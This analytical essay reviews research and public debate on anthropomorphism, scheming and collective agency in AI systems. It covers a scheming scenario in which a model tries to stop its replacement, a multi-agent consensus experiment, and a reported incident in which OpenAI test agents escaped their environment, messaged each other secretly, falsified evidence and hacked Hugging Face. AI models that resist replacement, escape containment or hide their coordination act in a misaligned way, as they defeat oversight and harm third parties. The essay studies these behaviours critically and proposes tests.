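Infants followed the turns of a faceless furry object after it had beeped in reply to them for a minute. A chatbot also replies to its user, but in sentences and for as long as the user likes. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) argues that this breaks a link between conversation and living bodies on which human judgment has always relied. Until recently, anything that could hold a long, fluent conversation was a living body that kept itself going, could be hurt, and persisted over time. Puppets and recordings imitated some features of conversation, but there was always a person behind them. According to Macrine, the brain therefore infers a living agent from conversation, even when the user knows that the speaker is a program.

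The hypothesis predicts that people's behavior toward a system will depend on the signals it gives rather than on what they say they believe about it. Macrine proposes testing this with two versions of the same language model, one that uses only text and one that adds a synthetic voice and speaks in the first person. Researchers would tell all participants that neither version has any understanding or inner life, and ask them to confirm this. Afterward they would ask whether the system has a mind. They would also record how quickly people correct its errors, how much personal information they disclose, and whether they take its advice. If Macrine is right, people will give the same answers about both versions but treat the one with a voice more like a person. The hypothesis would be undermined if people's behavior followed their stated beliefs or did not differ between the versions.

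Willard and Russell-Wilks would expect something different, because they think people stop inferring a mind once they have a better explanation. The evidence doesn't yet show which view is right. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 people in which a synthetic voice made a language model seem more human and its information seem more accurate. This shows that signals matter, but not that they matter regardless of belief. Macrine also cites a finding that many people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT, especially if they use it often. This finding fits the hypothesis less well than it seems to, because these people's reactions matched their stated beliefs.

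Even a clear gap would not show that evolution caused it. Everyone in these studies learned to talk from other people, which could produce the same expectation in childhood. Children who grow up talking to chatbots may eventually provide a better test, because the expectation should weaken in them only if it is learned.

Whether people are wrong to attribute a human quality to an AI system also depends on the quality. Macrine holds that current language models solve problems in pursuit of goals but do not maintain themselves as living things do. On this view, someone may be right to say that a coding program is trying to fix a bug but wrong to think that an insult hurts a chatbot.

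If the hypothesis is right, disclaimers will have little effect, and developers should change the interface instead. Macrine points out that a code-completion tool can run on the same model as a chatbot without seeming like a person. Changing the interface would reduce false alarms about feelings, but it could also cause misses, because removing the voice and the "I" doesn't remove any goals the model has.

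### What apes can teach about scheming

Researchers can over-attribute agency too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming if it secretly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with those its developers intended. In one of the ape studies, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers thought Washoe had invented a compound word, but there was also water in view, so she may have been naming the two things separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

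Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a strong theory, and attributed human traits too readily, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. Suppose a model is told to reach a goal at any cost, reads that engineers plan to replace it, and tries to stop them. It may want to survive, but it may also be following the instruction or continuing a familiar kind of story. Researchers could repeat the test without the words "at any cost", or with an equally dramatic message unrelated to replacement. If the model interferes just as often after the unrelated message, a wish to survive does not explain its behavior.

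One reply is that such controls matter less when researchers are only looking for failures. A single violation does refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules, but it does not show how often the model will break them or what causes it to. Another reply is that a model playing the part of a schemer can do as much damage as a sincere one. This is a good reason to take the behavior seriously, but the difference still matters for prevention, since changing the story might stop a model that is playing a part without stopping one that is really scheming.

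The comparison with apes is also limited, because the controls that Summerfield and colleagues want are much easier to provide for AI models than they were for apes in the 1970s. Researchers could not raise Nim a thousand times with one detail changed, but they can do something close to that with a model.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In the AI industry, an "AI agent" is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with several steps. The name does not settle whether a group of these programs is itself an agent. In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on an experiment that might seem to suggest that such a group is an agent. The paper behind the report first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). *Science Advances* published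 it in 2026 (AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*).

Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions, such as "k" or "z", with the group evenly divided. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asks which opinion it supports. It then repeats this with another agent. The agents have no memory, no instruction to agree, and nothing to gain by agreeing. The researchers avoided options such as "yes" and "no" because the models were strongly biased toward "yes".

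Let m be the lead of one opinion, calculated as its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chose that opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Suppose 600 agents out of 1,000 favor "k", so that m = 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses "k" with a probability of 55 percent. That is less than the 60 percent who already hold it, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 69 percent and the lead tends to grow. The change comes at β = 1.

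A growing lead can stop short of complete agreement. With β = 2, the group settles at about 979 to 21, because a few agents keep straying. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group of N agents will readily become unanimous only if β is greater than about ½ ln N, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. At that value of β, about one agent in 1,000 would stray from a unanimous group.

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. The preprint reports how long 1,000 copies of GPT-4 Turbo took to agree, but from only one run. All these models date from 2024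 or earlier, so the limits may be quite different for current ones.

Researchers disagree about why large groups fail. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the failure to perception. In its tests, models recognized a 75 percent majority in groups of every size but had more trouble noticing a slight majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline when they gave models simple counting tasks of different lengths, and concluded that the social setting mattered. These results may be compatible, since a model can count well when asked to count and still overlook a narrow majority when asked for its opinion.

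The experiment shows only coupling. The formula also describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. Order appears once the coupling passes a threshold, as with Huygens's clocks. Given its other assumptions, Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem rules out a collective agent when the members choose by a fixed rule, as they did here. A group whose members only follow the majority would stick with "k" even if "k" became harmful. A better test of whether the group has a goal would be to reveal, after it has agreed on "k", that "k" now harms every member, and see whether the group switches.

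Giordano De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can cooperate on complex tasks. He also warned that individually well-behaved agents could settle into a harmful consensus purely by conforming. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), an essay written with Harry Law, describes another way for harm to arise without a common goal. In its example, 100 fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on and profit, so fewer captains may turn back next time. In either case, it would be a mistake to suspect a ringleader, and also a mistake to dismiss the danger because there isn't one.

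### Goals in one program and plans in another

In *Decomposing Agency* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe how people might miss a real agent. They list four things an effective agent needs: goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to carry out plans. A single person has all four, so people tend to assume that an AI agent will be a single model with all four. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that separate components could also supply them.

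A landlord's software might have three parts. One program tracks vacancies and income, a language model suggests ways to meet a target, and a third program posts rents and sends bills. The target is a line that a manager wrote in a settings file last year. The city then bans one of the landlord's fees. The tracker registers the fall in income, the language model suggests a different charge, and the billing program adds it. The system as a whole has worked around an obstacle, although the tracker only reports, the language model only answers questions, and the billing program only follows instructions.

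An auditor who tested only the language model could correctly report that it did not pursue the landlord's income. The actor and the critic posed the same problem, since they pursued reward together although neither aimed at it. To find the agent in the landlord case, the auditor would have to change the target in the settings file and check whether the rest of the system adjusted to pursue the new one.

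The auditor might also decide that the manager is the agent and the software is a tool. That is reasonable if the manager reviews the charges and would stop any that seemed unfair. But if nobody has looked at the system for a year, the file now predicts what the system will do, rather than the manager's wishes.

The idea that a mind could be made of mindless parts is much older. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed in 1986 that intelligence arises when many simple processes, none of which thinks, join together in the right way (Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). How they join matters because the four ingredients are easy to find. A weather service, a farmer's wish for a good harvest, an almanac and a tractor include all four, but they form one agent only if the forecast changes the plan and the plan moves the tractor.

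### The Hugging Face dispute

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, secretly exchanged messages and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, based a report on 70,000 of the agents' messages. People soon began arguing publicly about the messages and whether to describe the agents in human terms.

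The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started the argument at the end of August with an essay, also available as a recording, *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026). In Patel's account, three secret AI "civilizations" arose at OpenAI within three months, each from the ruins of the last. In a passage included in the newsletter Import AI (2026), he described agents that falsified evidence and sacrificed themselves for the good of the "collective". In *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Wright (2026) thought the essay took what some would call fanciful liberties.

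The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's essay "dangerously misleading". He objects that the agents it describes do not feel excitement, experience time, want things, figure things out or die, and says they follow their code as water follows a slope. Seth fears that describing the agents in human terms will distract people from OpenAI's lax containment, mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reprints Seth's criticism with approval in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), and he too sees anthropomorphism as a serious danger.

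Seth's list mixes two kinds of claim. Feeling excited and experiencing time require consciousness, and nothing in the messages establishes that the agents are conscious. Wanting something and figuring something out, in Dennett's sense, require only that we can predict what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The agents did follow their code, but they would have been running the same code if they had ignored one another. A chess program also follows its code, and an opponent can't predict from that fact alone where it will move its queen.

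Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, makes this argument from prediction in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026). The agents Goedecke discusses persuaded others to sacrifice themselves, worked on tasks that did not help them, divided into planners and executors, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. According to Goedecke, someone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like could have expected all this, while someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new theory for each behavior. Goedecke adds that people can say Amazon "wants" something, or that the chess program Stockfish is protecting its king, without thinking either is conscious.

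These examples are good support for the intentional stance but not for anthropomorphism. Stockfish is easier to predict if we treat it as having a goal, but it plays quite unlike a person. Predicting that agents will be "human-like" is also vague, because people sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, so either behavior would seem to confirm it. A useful prediction would have to include when agents will do each. In a footnote, Goedecke says that anyone who expects a program trained on human text to act like a human has already accepted the human-like view. That may be so, but then the two sides agree about how the agents behave and disagree mainly about whether to call that behavior "human-like".

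The psychologist Michael Morris, whose earlier research showed how people talk about stock markets as agents, distinguishes swarms from tribes. In a swarm, each member responds to its neighbors, as birds in a flock do. In a tribe, members share norms, admire some members more than others, and keep institutions going over time. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that OpenAI's agents formed a tribe. They adopted shared commands such as HOLD and VETO, created identity badges when impostors appeared, and considered how others would later judge them. Morris also says that they were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, but the behavior could show that they formed a tribe without showing that they had this awareness.

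The strength of this evidence depends partly on what the agents had been told to do. Morris writes that each agent was supposed to compete alone. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that they were coordinating as instructed and leaving a record because their directives required it. The accounts conflict, and the difference matters because Riedl's results suggest that telling agents to complement one another can be enough to produce coordination. Higgins also notes that METR's report did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the report is better evidence of what the agents wrote than of why nothing stopped them.

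The messages may make the agents look more human than their actions would. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that language models do their work in mathematics but communicate in English, so the message board looked like a group of people talking. Selective quotation makes this worse, because even if only one message in 1,000 sounded heroic, 70,000 messages would supply 70 heroic quotations. Summerfield and colleagues found the same problem with anecdotes in research on apes.

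Too little anthropomorphism also carries risks. In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warns that people who think of AI systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less capable than they are. But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works on AI governance at the same company, wants researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing". Hurley found that neither employer nor profession predicted which side a person would take.

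### What each description predicts

The philosopher Raphaël Millière took a middle position, that describing AI systems in terms of intentions is justified when the description supports counterfactual claims that someone can test. A counterfactual claim is one about what would have happened if something had been different. This makes the choice of words depend on experiments, and it applies equally to "the agents wanted to help" and "the agents just followed their code". The people in the dispute mostly did not spell out such predictions, but their descriptions imply some:

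| Description | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software failure (Seth, Marcus, Higgins) | Agents do whatever their training and permissions make likely, and better containment is enough to stop them | Agents drop a working method once it no longer helps the others, and look for one that does |
| Human-like agents (Goedecke) | Arguments, reputation and fairness sway agents much as they sway people | Agents respond in the same way to good reasons and to nonsense |
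| Civilizations (Patel) | A new group builds on what earlier groups left behind | A group with no access to earlier records develops the same practices just as fast |
| A tribe (Morris) | Newcomers learn the norms and members reject impostors | Agents follow any nearby message, whoever wrote it |
| A group agent (List) | The group keeps its goal when members and methods change | The project ends when a few particular agents stop |

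A group of AI agents could have norms like a tribe's, pursue a goal as a group agent does, and at the same time have caused trouble only because of poor containment. Evidence that some agents refused to cooperate does not rule out a group agent, because a company can be one even when some of its employees refuse to cooperate.

The reports of self-sacrifice show how Millière's standard could help. Seth mentions a debate over whether the agents gave themselves up for the group or were doomed anyway and had no reason not to help. Seth's answer was that they did neither. But each explanation, along with the possibility that the agents were acting out a heroic story, predicts something different about when an agent would use up its own budget on a risky experiment:

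| Situation | For the group | Nothing to lose | Acting out a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task can still succeed, and others would benefit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its own task is hopeless, and others would benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its own task is hopeless, and nobody would benefit | No | No | Yes |

The situation in the middle row may best fit the incident, but it cannot distinguish the explanations. According to Morris, one agent persuaded others that they had "nothing left to lose". Import AI quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as saying that agents often wanted to help their peers even when this did nothing for their own tasks. This is evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about its own score, but an agent could still have helped because its own task was already lost. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would have to create the other two situations in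 a properly sealed environment and make sure the agents knew which one they were in.

The group might also meet List's conditions for agency. A shared message board could store the group's goal and its picture of its surroundings, and commands such as VETO could help the group act on them. To test this, an experimenter could replace half the agents partway through and block the plan they had agreed on. If the newcomers read the board and the group found another way to the same goal, the case for calling it an agent would be much stronger than for the 1,000 agents choosing between "k" and "z".

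The answer could affect who pays for the damage, though perhaps less than Seth fears. In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, List discusses "responsibility gaps", where a company or an AI system causes harm that nobody can trace to an individual's fault. The law fills some of these gaps by holding the company itself liable. This is harder with a group of AI agents, which, unlike a company, may have no assets to take. But calling the agents a group does not excuse the people who ran the test. Goedecke compares the agents to overenthusiastic interns, whose employer would be responsible for a break-in even though interns undoubtedly have minds.

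### When most alarms are false

Suppose researchers develop a fairly good test for collective agents, and a company uses it on 1,000 AI deployments, five of which contain a collective agent. The test catches 90 percent of the deployments that contain one and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that don't. All these figures are invented.

| | Collective agent | No collective agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
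| Test raises an alarm | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Only 4.5 of the 54.25 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct. Collective agents are so rare in this example that even a small error rate among the other 995 deployments produces far more alarms than the five real cases do. An investigator who treated each alarm as a discovery would nearly always be wrong. Switching the test off would also be a mistake, since an alarm raises the chance of a collective agent from 0.5 percent to about 8 percent.

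Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm the response does. The threshold formula for fleeing from predators implies that acting on an alarm with an 8 percent chance of being right is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. Suppose a missed collective agent does 100 units of harm, and pausing a deployment for a day to read its records does one unit but prevents the 100. Pausing after every alarm then does about 50 units of harm through false alarms and prevents 450. But if the only possible response is a month's shutdown that does 20 units of harm, the false alarms do 995 units, and it would be better to ignore every alarm.

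A check that takes little effort can also show where a more drastic response is justified. Suppose the company runs a second test, just as accurate, on every deployment that the first one flags. Both tests will flag about four of the five real cases and two or three false ones, so about 62 percent of the deployments flagged twice are real cases. Shutting those deployments down would waste about 50 units and prevent about 405. But requiring both tests to agree misses nearly one real case in five, instead of one in ten.

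That calculation assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the agents' messages, the same dramatic message could trigger a false alarm in both, and the second alarm would add little evidence. A better second test would change something, such as the agents' membership or how their actions affect the goal. The company also needs some idea of how common collective agents are. If the 1,000 deployments included 50 collective agents instead of five, nearly half of the first test's alarms would be correct. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for real deployments.
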